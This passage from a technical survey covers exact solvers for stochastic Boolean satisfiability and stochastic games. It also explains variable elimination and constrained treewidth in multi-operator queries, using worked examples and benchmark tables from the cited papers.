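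These programs choose good moves within a time limit. A search for the exact value of a query must either examine each branch or prove that it can skip that branch.

### Littman's threshold procedure

For SSAT, Littman described an exact procedure in 1999. It extends a standard method for ordinary satisfiability, which sets one variable at a time and simplifies the formula after each step. The question is whether the value of the formula reaches a threshold θ. When the procedure has to try both values of a variable, it works as follows:

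- **"There exists":** If the first value reaches θ, stop. Otherwise, test the second value against θ.
- **Fair coin:** Let v be the result for the first value. If v/2 is at least θ, the answer is "yes". If (v + 1)/2 is below θ, it is "no". Otherwise, the second value must reach 2θ − v.

The procedure often doesn't have to try both values of a variable. If a clause has shrunk to a single variable, one value of that variable would make the formula false, so a player has to choose the other. If the variable is random, the procedure assumes the value that satisfies the clause, doubles the threshold and halves the result. A player can also safely set a variable to true if it appears only without negation. This shortcut doesn't work for random variables, because both of their values contribute to the average.

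Take the earlier formula that is true when x, y and z all agree:

$$\exists x\; \mathsf{R}\, y\; \exists z \;\; (\lnot x \lor y) \land (\lnot y \lor z) \land (\lnot z \lor x)$$

Let y be a fair coin and θ be 0.4. If the procedure tries x = true first, the first clause shrinks to y. The procedure then sets y to true and raises the threshold to 0.8. The second clause shrinks to z, so the player sets z to true. This satisfies every clause and gives a value of 1, which the procedure halves to 0.5. Since 0.5 is above 0.4, the answer is "yes". The search visits one of the eight leaves and doesn't need to try x = false.

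### Measured difficulty in 1999

Littman tested the procedure on 1,000 random formulas with 20 variables and up to 141 clauses. He varied the number of clauses and the threshold, and turned the same formulas into different problems by changing the quantifiers. All the problems were easy with few clauses, hardest at some intermediate number and easier again with many.

He then compared the problems at their hardest settings. Complexity theory suggests that SAT should be the easiest, followed by MAJSAT, E-MAJSAT and SSAT. The measured order, from easiest to hardest, was SAT, E-MAJSAT, SSAT and MAJSAT.

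Littman's explanation is that random variables offer fewer opportunities for pruning. One good value is enough for a "there exists" variable, but averaging over a random variable usually requires trying both values. Every variable in MAJSAT is random, but only half were random in the SSAT and E-MAJSAT problems, which took similar amounts of work. The problems also became steadily easier as random variables were replaced, one by one, with variables whose values could be chosen.

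This doesn't contradict the theory, which is about worst cases in long formulas. Twenty variables have only about a million combinations of values, and random formulas may lack the structure that makes the worst cases hard. The experiment also tested only one procedure. *Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability*, by Littman, Majercik and Pitassi, later added algorithms that rely on random search.

### What later solvers add

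*SharpSSAT* (Fan and Jiang, 2023) combines several ways of avoiding repeated work. The solver first checks whether the remaining clauses fall into groups (components) that share no variables. If so, it solves each group separately and multiplies the results. Two groups of ten variables have 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 combinations to try, compared with over a million for all twenty variables together.

The solver also stores the value of each group in a cache. In an example with seven variables, the first random variable splits the tree in two. The first half is worth 0.75. In the second half, the remaining clauses form two groups that the solver has already seen, so it gets 0.75 again without further search.

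Another technique, clause learning, comes from SAT solvers. When a branch fails, the solver works out which combination of values caused the failure and adds a clause that excludes it. Clause learning can interfere with caching, because the solver may store wrong values for other groups while it is in a failed branch. SharpSSAT deletes those entries.

The solver can also return a policy. Fan and Jiang note that previous SSAT solvers gave only the probability. The solver records its decisions during the search, then expresses each "there exists" variable as a function of the earlier random variables. A separate program can insert these functions into the formula and calculate how often they succeed. This confirms that the reported probability is achievable, but doesn't rule out a better policy. In one of their examples, a policy succeeds with probability 0.4 although the best one always succeeds.

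*A Sharp Leap from Quantified Boolean Formula to Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability Solving*, by Chen, Huang and Jiang, presents ClauSSat, a solver that instead sets a whole block of variables at once and checks which clauses remain unsatisfied. If two settings of a random block leave the same clauses, the solver needs to search only one of them. In a "there exists" block, it can skip a setting that leaves the same clauses as another setting plus some more, because extra clauses can't increase the probability of success. If ClauSSat runs out of time, it still gives bounds on the answer.

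Fan and Jiang tested five solvers on 357 formulas, with 1,000 seconds for each:

| Solver | Formulas solved |
|---|---|
| SharpSSAT | 232 |
| ElimSSAT | 226 |
| ClauSSat | 196 |
| Prime | 186 |
| DC-SSAT | 177 |

Without clause learning and the shortcut for variables that appear with only one sign, SharpSSAT solved only 208 formulas. No solver was best on every type of formula. ClauSSat solved all 60 formulas in a family about controlling companies, while SharpSSAT solved 28. ElimSSAT's result isn't fully comparable because the solver rounds probabilities to four binary digits.

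### Games as stochastic answer set programs

These tests included only "there exists" and random variables. He and Thielscher also needed "for all" variables to represent an opponent, so they used a version of SharpSSAT that accepts all three kinds. They call it the only publicly available solver for XSSAT.

He and Thielscher start from a description of a game's rules in a standard language for general game-playing programs. They translate it into answer set programming, in which a program consists of logical rules and constraints. A solution, called an answer set, is a set of facts that satisfies the program and includes only facts that the rules justify. They put a prefix of "there exists", "for all" and random quantifiers in front of such a program and call the result stochastic quantified answer set programming. Once all the variables in the prefix have values, the program counts as 1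 if it has an answer set and 0 if it doesn't.

The translation makes a copy of the rules for each time step. It requires every player to make one legal move per step until the game ends, and it requires the first player to win within a fixed number of steps. The "for all" variables encode the number of the opponent's move in binary. If that number belongs to a legal move, the opponent has to make it. Otherwise, "there exists" variables set the opponent's move to a legal one that suits the first player, so the opponent gains nothing by naming an illegal move. Random variables determine the chance moves, with each legal move equally likely. Existing software converts the program into clauses, and SharpSSAT evaluates the resulting XSSAT formula.

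He and Thielscher compared this method with an expectiminimax program that stores the value of each position it evaluates and reuses that value when another sequence of moves leads to the same position. Both methods ran on a laptop with a limit of 1,200 seconds per problem.

In the stochastic versions of tic-tac-toe, Connect-3 and Connect-4, a player chooses a cell, which gets the player's mark with probability p and the opponent's mark otherwise. In stochastic Nim, players take one or two pieces from a pile, and whoever takes the last piece wins. After each turn, a piece is added to the pile with probability p. The game is a draw if nobody has won after each player has made as many moves as there were pieces at the start.

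The table gives the highest probability of winning that the first player can guarantee, and the time each method took to find it:

| Game | Size | p | First player wins | XSSAT (seconds) | Expectiminimax (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 3 × 3 | 0.5 | 47.46% | 4.2 | 10.7 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 3 × 3 | 0.8 | 42.20% | 9.0 | 23.2 |
| Connect-3 | 4 × 4 | 0.5 | 50.10% | 47.8 | 103.4 |
| Connect-3 | 4 × 4 | 0.8 | 60.75% | 151.8 | 205.4 |
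| Connect-4 | 4 × 4 | 0.5 | 37.20% | 63.3 | over 1,200 |
| Connect-4 | 4 × 4 | 0.8 | 26.26% | 179.2 | over 1,200 |
| Nim | 30 pieces | 0.5 | 50.00% | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Nim | 100 pieces | 0.5 | 50.00% | 290.2 | 7.2 |

XSSAT was faster than expectiminimax on all the board games, but with p = 0.8, neither could solve 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe, 5 × 5 Connect-3 or 5 × 4 Connect-4 in time. The comparison also depends on how the programs were written. The expectiminimax program works out the legal moves in Prolog, a logic programming language, and a version written for a single game might be much faster.

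The percentages count a draw as a failure because the minimum represents an opponent who only wants to stop the first player from winning. In Connect-3 with p = 0.8, the second player can guarantee a win with probability 39.24%. This and the first player's guarantee add up to almost 100%, so very few games can end in a draw when both players follow these policies. In Connect-4, the two guarantees are 26.26% and 42.87%, so up to 31% of games can end in a draw under the corresponding policies. An opponent who prefers winning to drawing may therefore play differently from the opponent in the formula.

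The ranking reverses for Nim because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. A position is defined by the step number and the height of the pile. With 100 pieces, the encoding has 400 steps and the pile never grows above its starting height, so there are at most about 40,000 positions. The expectiminimax program evaluates each one only once, which amounts to dynamic programming. The XSSAT formula has over a million clauses, far more than current solvers can handle efficiently. XSSAT did even worse when He and Thielscher asked for the second player's chances. With 30 pieces, it took 342 seconds and expectiminimax took 0.5. With 100 pieces, XSSAT ran out of time.

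They also tested whether the position of auxiliary variables in the prefix matters. These variables record facts such as which moves are legal, and earlier moves fully determine their values. For games without chance, some QBF solvers work much faster if these variables come as early as possible. For SharpSSAT, their position made little difference in most cases. He and Thielscher suspect that this is because the solver can fill in values that follow from earlier choices before reaching those variables in the prefix. One exception was ordinary 5 × 5 Connect-3 against a random opponent, where placing them earlier cut the time from 150 seconds to 19.

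They see more room for improvement in how SharpSSAT handles "for all" variables. After it finishes a branch, it goes back to the most recent one and tries the other value, even if that variable had nothing to do with the result. QBF solvers can avoid this through cube learning, the counterpart of clause learning. When the first player wins a branch, the solver records which of the opponent's choices mattered. It can then skip other branches in which the opponent makes those choices, because the first player can win them the same way.

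## Eliminating variables one at a time, and which orders are allowed

In stochastic Nim, storing the value of each position saved far more work than skipping branches, because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. Variable elimination makes this kind of saving without following any sequences of moves. A search goes through the prefix from left to right and gives each variable a value. Variable elimination starts at the right-hand end and removes the variables one at a time. For each variable, one does the following:

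1. Gather the local functions that mention the variable.
2. Combine them into one function.
3. Eliminate the variable from this function with its operator from the prefix.
4. Put the result back among the remaining functions.

Functions that don't involve the variable stay as they are. The final result is a number, or a function of the free variables if the query has any.

### A chain of ten stages

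Take a water pump that is working on the first of ten mornings. Each day, its keeper either guards or services it. A saboteur sees this choice and either attacks or stays away, and chance then determines whether the pump works the next morning. The keeper wants it to work after the tenth day. The probabilities that it works the next morning are:

| Pump this morning | Keeper | Saboteur attacks | Saboteur stays away |
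|---|---|---|---|
| Working | guards | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Working | services | 0.5 | 1 |
| Broken | guards | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Broken | services | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Let aₜ be the keeper's choice on day t, bₜ the saboteur's choice and sₜ the state of the pump the next morning. The query is

$$\max_{a_1} \min_{b_1} \sum_{s_1} \cdots \max_{a_{10}} \min_{b_{10}} \sum_{s_{10}} \; \Big( \prod_{t=1}^{10} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t, b_t) \Big) \times U(s_{10})$$

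where U is 1 if the pump works at the end and 0 if not. There are 30 variables with two values each, so a full search visits 2³⁰ leaves, or just over a billion.

Elimination starts with s₁₀. Only U and the last day's probabilities involve it, and together they form a table over s₉, a₁₀, b₁₀ and s₁₀ with 16 entries. Summing over s₁₀ leaves the eight numbers in the table above. Taking the minimum over the saboteur's choice leaves the four in the "attacks" column, and taking the maximum over the keeper's choice leaves two: 0.8 if the pump works on the last morning and 0.4 if it is broken. These two numbers form a function of s₉ that replaces U.

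The ninth day works the same way. A working pump is now worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, and a broken one 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56. After ten rounds, the value of the query is about 0.667. The ten tables have at most 160 entries in total. An eleventh day would add 16 more, but would multiply the number of leaves in the search tree by eight.

The prefix lets the keeper react to everything that has happened so far, but the calculation shows that only the pump's current state matters. The keeper should guard a working pump and service a broken one.

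### When a function can stay out of the calculation

Pralet and colleagues first describe a naive version of the algorithm, which combines all the local functions before it eliminates any variables. For the pump, this would create a table with a billion entries. Combining only the functions that mention the variable being eliminated keeps the tables smaller. The general rules of the PFU framework allow this for probabilities and for rules about permitted choices, but not always for utilities. Pralet and colleagues give two further axioms, either of which is enough to allow it for utilities too.

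Axiom Ax1 requires plausibilities and utilities to have the same scale and the same operators, so that one operator combines all the local functions. The pump satisfies it because its local functions all combine by multiplication. So do optimistic possibility degrees, which combine by minimum, and surprise ranks, which combine by addition. The same operator can also combine the feasibility functions if "true" is replaced with the operator's identity element and "false" with the unfeasible value ◊.

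Ordinary expected utility violates Ax1 because probabilities multiply while gains and costs add. Wilson and Marinescu (2020), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Influence Diagram Computation with Partially Ordered Preferences*, work through an example with two utility functions. A prospector can pay 10 for a seismic test, then sees the result and decides whether to drill. The amount of oil has three possible levels, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, at which drilling earns −70, 50 and 200. The query is

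$$\max_{\text{test}} \sum_{\text{result}} \max_{\text{drill}} \sum_{\text{oil}} \; P(\text{oil})\, P(\text{result} \mid \text{oil}, \text{test}) \times \big( U_1(\text{test}) + U_2(\text{oil}, \text{drill}) \big)$$

The cost of the test, U₁, does not mention the oil. But one cannot simply set it aside while eliminating the oil. If P is the product of the two probabilities, then

$$\sum_{\text{oil}} P \times (U_1 + U_2) \;=\; \Big( \sum_{\text{oil}} P \Big) \times U_1 \;+\; \sum_{\text{oil}} P \times U_2$$

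The factor in front of U₁ is the probability of the test result. The most promising result, a "closed" pattern, has probability 0.204, so only 0.204 of the cost belongs to that branch. Leaving U₁ unchanged would subtract the full cost of 10 three times, once for each possible result. Testing is worth 52.75 before its cost, so the correct value is 42.75, but the faulty calculation gives 22.75. If the test cost 15, the mistake would reverse the decision, because testing would appear to be worth 7.75 instead of 37.75, while drilling without a test is worth 20.

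The axiom Ax2 covers this case. It requires the operator that combines utilities to be the same as the one that aggregates weighted utilities. Both are addition here, which is why the sum splits in two. For pessimistic possibility degrees, both are the minimum. One can then work with pairs (p, u) of a probability and a utility:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(p_1, u_1) \otimes (p_2, u_2) &= (p_1 p_2,\; u_1 + u_2) \\
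\textstyle\sum_x (p, u) &= \Big( \textstyle\sum_x p,\;\; \textstyle\sum_x p\,u \,\big/ \textstyle\sum_x p \Big) \\
\max_x (p, u) &= (p,\; \max_x u)
\end{aligned}
$$

Probabilities start as pairs (P, 0) and utilities as pairs (1, U). A single operator now combines them, so elimination works as it does under Ax1. If the prospector sees a closed pattern and drills, eliminating the oil variable gives (0.204, 186.8). Combining this with (1, −10) gives (0.204, 176.8). After all the eliminations, the pair for testing is (1, 42.75). The prospector should take the test, then drill unless the pattern is "diffuse", the least promising result.

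Wilson and Marinescu also extend elimination to utilities that are only partially ordered, for example when money and health have no common scale. Maximizing then gives a set of values, none worse than another. They prove that the final set is equivalent to the set of best achievable expected utilities.

### Constrained treewidth

Eliminating a variable creates a function of all the other variables in the gathered functions. The width of an elimination order is the largest number of variables in any function it creates. For the pump, eliminating sₜ leaves a function of sₜ₋₁, aₜ and bₜ, so the width is 3.

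The treewidth of a network is the smallest width that any order achieves. The constrained treewidth, w, counts only the orders that the prefix allows, in which every group of variables goes before the groups to its left. With n variables of at most d values each and m local functions, elimination takes time at most on the order of

$$m \cdot n \cdot \ln(d) \cdot d^{\,w+1}$$

The corresponding bound for search has dⁿ in place of d^(w+1). For the pump, dⁿ is 2³⁰ and d^(w+1) is 2⁴. However, elimination also needs memory that grows exponentially with w, while search needs little.

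Even without a prefix, the best order is hard to find, because minimising the width is NP-hard (Cooper, de Givry and Schiex, 2020, *Graphical models*). There are useful heuristics, but on large networks even a simple one may take longer than answering the query. Cooper, de Givry and Schiex also report that the fastest optimisation methods in practice are forms of tree search, despite their worse theoretical bounds. Pure elimination is practical only if the treewidth is small.

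A prefix can make the constrained treewidth much larger than the ordinary one. Suppose twenty partners each call heads or tails before a fair coin lands, and they win only if every call is right:

$$\max_{x_1, \ldots, x_{20}} \; \sum_y \; \tfrac12 \prod_{i=1}^{20} [x_i = y]$$

Each function links one call to the coin, so the network is a star with the coin at its centre. Its treewidth is 1, because eliminating a call leaves a function of the coin alone. But the coin comes last in the prefix, so it has to be eliminated first. This leaves a function of all twenty calls, with over a million entries, so the constrained treewidth is 20. Eliminating the calls first would give a value of 1 instead of ½, because the partners would then know how the coin had landed.

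### Finding the orders that a prefix really requires

Often the prefix imposes more restrictions than the problem needs. In *Decomposition of multi-operator queries on semiring-based graphical models*, Pralet, Schiex and Verfaillie use the scopes of the functions to find which restrictions matter. Their method goes through the prefix from right to left, rewriting the expression instead of computing tables. It puts each variable's operator in front of only the parts that mention that variable. If one of these parts begins with the same operator, the method merges the two operators, because their variables can then be eliminated in any order.

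The method can also copy a variable if its elimination operator is the same as the combination operator. For example, "for all" eliminates a variable using "and", so if two conditions must both hold for every value of y, one can check each condition separately with its own copy of y. Pralet and colleagues prove that, with a single combination operator, copying is guaranteed to be valid only when the two operators are the same. It fails for the minimum of a product. If one function of y has the values 1 and ½, and another has the values ½ and 1, the minimum of their product is ½, but the product of their minimums is ¼.

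In their main example, Cᵢⱼ is a constraint on xᵢ and xⱼ:

$$\forall x_1\, \exists x_2\, \exists x_3\, \forall x_4\, \exists x_5 \;\; (C_{34} \land C_{14} \land C_{15} \land C_{25} \land C_{35})$$

If one follows the prefix, x₅ goes first and leaves a function of x₁, x₂ and x₃, so the constrained treewidth is 3. The rewriting proceeds as follows:

1. x₅ appears in C₁₅, C₂₅ and C₃₅, so "there exists x₅" goes in front of these three constraints only.
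2. x₄ appears in C₃₄ and C₁₄. Its quantifier is "for all", so each of these constraints gets its own copy.
3. x₃ appears in the copy with C₃₄ and in the part that begins with x₅. Both x₃ and x₅ have "there exists", so they merge into one group.
4. x₂ joins the same group.
5. x₁ appears in two separate parts, and each gets its own copy.

The result is

$$\big( \forall x_1 \forall x_4\; C_{14} \big) \;\land\; \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \exists x_3 \exists x_5\, \big( C_{15} \land C_{25} \land C_{35} \land \forall x_4\, C_{34} \big)$$

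One can now eliminate x₂ and x₃ before x₅, and no step leaves a function of more than one variable. The width has fallen from 3 to 1, whereas without copying it would be 2. If each variable has ten values, the largest table shrinks from 10,000 entries to 100.

The rewritten expression is a tree in which each node has only one kind of operator. Since the variables within a node can be eliminated in any order, standard methods can divide them into small clusters. Each cluster computes a table and passes it to the cluster above. Pralet and colleagues call this structure a multi-operator cluster tree. They prove that its width is never greater than the constrained treewidth of the original query, and that the rewriting takes polynomial time.

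They also estimated the widths of quantified Boolean formulas from a public library:

| Formula | Variables | Quantifier alternations | Width with the original prefix | Width after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adder-2-sat | 332 | 5 | 24 | 12 |
| adder-12-sat | 3,822 | 5 | 929 | 92 |
| k-branch-n-1 | 133 | 7 | 43 | 22 |
| k-branch-n-9 | 3,163 | 23 | 1,201 | 166 |
| robots-1-5-2-1.6 | 6,916 | 3 | 2,213 | 2,213 |

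The "robots" formulas gained nothing, which Pralet and colleagues link to their small number of alternations. Even a large reduction may not be enough for elimination, since a width of 92 still means a table of up to 2⁹³ entries, about 10²⁸. But a search solver can also use the extra freedom when it chooses the next variable. Pralet and colleagues think this explains the speed-ups another researcher had already achieved with a similar technique for quantified Boolean formulas.

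### Copying chance variables in influence diagrams

Additive utilities allow another kind of copying. Suppose twenty stallholders with a common purse order their stock before they know the weather. The weather, y, affects everybody's profit, so the network is a star like the one for the coin game, and the constrained treewidth is again 20. But the expected total is the sum of the expected profits:

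$$\max_{x_1, \ldots, x_{20}} \sum_y P(y) \sum_{i=1}^{20} U_i(x_i, y) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{20} \; \max_{x_i} \sum_y P(y)\, U_i(x_i, y)$$

Each order now has its own copy of the weather, and the width is 1. The coin game does not split this way because its functions are multiplied.

This step is impossible with the probability-utility pairs, since a sum over combined pairs does not split into separate sums. Pralet and colleagues therefore keep probabilities and utilities separate in their method for influence diagrams. The method produces a multi-operator cluster DAG, which is a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree because several utilities may need the same probability calculation. It also avoids the division that pairs require, which they say is commonly believed to be necessary.

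It also removes chance variables whose probabilities add up to 1. In one of their examples, a decision d affects two payoffs that depend on correlated chance variables r₁ and r₂:

$$\max_d \sum_{r_1, r_2} P(r_1)\, P(r_2 \mid r_1) \times \big( U(d, r_1) + U(d, r_2) + U(d) \big)$$

If r₁ and r₂ are today's and tomorrow's weather, calculating today's payoff requires only today's probabilities, because tomorrow's add up to 1. Calculating tomorrow's payoff requires only the overall probabilities for tomorrow, found by eliminating r₁. Each calculation involves at most two variables, whereas pairs would require three, so the width falls from 2 to 1.

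The gain can be much greater if the prefix switches operators more often. In the example from the section on operator order, the prefix has a maximum over x₁, …, xₙ, a sum over y and a maximum over xₙ₊₁, but only x₁ shares a function with y. Eliminating xₙ₊₁ first gives a width of n, and the free order gives 1. Pralet and colleagues prove that their width is never greater than the width with pairs. They had not yet tested the method experimentally.

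### The same problem in databases

A database query may ask for a total, a maximum or a count over several linked tables, and the order of these operations affects how long the query takes. *FAQ* (Abo Khamis, Ngo and Rudra, 2015) defines a functional aggregate query as a prefix of operators applied to a product of functions, where each variable can have its own operator. This is close to a PFU query under Ax1. If true is 1 and false is 0, "there exists" is a maximum and "for all" is a product.

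This basic definition requires all the operators except the product to have the same identity element, so it doesn't cover an opponent who minimizes a probability. Including 0 in a sum or maximum of non-negative numbers doesn't change the result, but including 0 in a minimum makes the result 0. Abo Khamis and colleagues describe ways to convert some operators that don't qualify.

The InsideOut algorithm eliminates variables from tables that list only non-zero entries. Suppose three tables, each with N rows, link the pairs (d, e), (e, f) and (d, f). Combining two of the tables first can take on the order of N² steps, while using all three at once takes about N^1.5. For 10,000 rows, that means a million steps instead of 100 million.

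As with influence diagrams, a better order can save much more. Abo Khamis, Ngo and Rudra (2017), in *Juggling Functions Inside a Database*, give the example

$$\sum_{v,\,z} \; \max_x \; \sum_y \; f(v,x)\, g(v,y)\, h(y,z) \;=\; \sum_{v,\,y,\,z} \; \max_x \; f(v,x)\, g(v,y)\, h(y,z)$$

On the left, eliminating y first combines g and h, which can take N² steps. On the right, one can eliminate x, then z, then y, each in time roughly proportional to N. The two sides are equal because x shares a function only with v.

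In an extreme case, maxima and sums alternate over six variables, but one function contains all the maximised variables and another contains all the summed ones. Based on the prefix alone, only one order is allowed, but all 720 orders give the same answer. Abo Khamis and colleagues characterise exactly which orders are valid whatever numbers the tables contain, and give a polynomial-time test for any order. Finding the best valid order is NP-hard, so they use an approximation.

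InsideOut is part of the commercial database engine LogicBlox. Abo Khamis and colleagues report that using it to train machine-learning models inside the database was orders of magnitude faster than exporting the data to R or Python.

### Small treewidth with many quantifiers

If the constrained treewidth is small, elimination is fast however often the operators alternate. A small ordinary treewidth guarantees much less. *Lower Bounds for QBFs of Bounded Treewidth* (2019) describes an algorithm by Hubie Chen whose running time is polynomial in the length of the formula but grows with the treewidth as a tower of exponentials, with one level for each block of identical quantifiers.

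To see where the levels come from, suppose two halves of a formula share three Boolean variables, which have 2³ = 8 combinations of values. With a single block of "there exists" variables, one only has to record which combinations each half allows. If a block of "for all" variables follows, a choice in one half leaves the opponent a set of combinations, and one has to record which of the 2⁸ = 256 possible sets the player can achieve. A third block requires records about sets of these sets, of which there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

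The 2019 paper proves that if the exponential-time hypothesis holds, no algorithm can do significantly better than this tower. Because of the refutation described in the section on complexity, that proof no longer settles whether a lower tower is possible.

A problem with only two operators can be hard even when the links between its functions form a tree. Abo Khamis and colleagues cite a result by Pichler and Skritek about counting the answers to a database query whose tables are linked without cycles. "There exists" binds some of the variables, so the prefix consists of sums over the counted variables followed by maxima over the others. This problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula. It becomes tractable if either the number of counted variables or the size of the tables is fixed.
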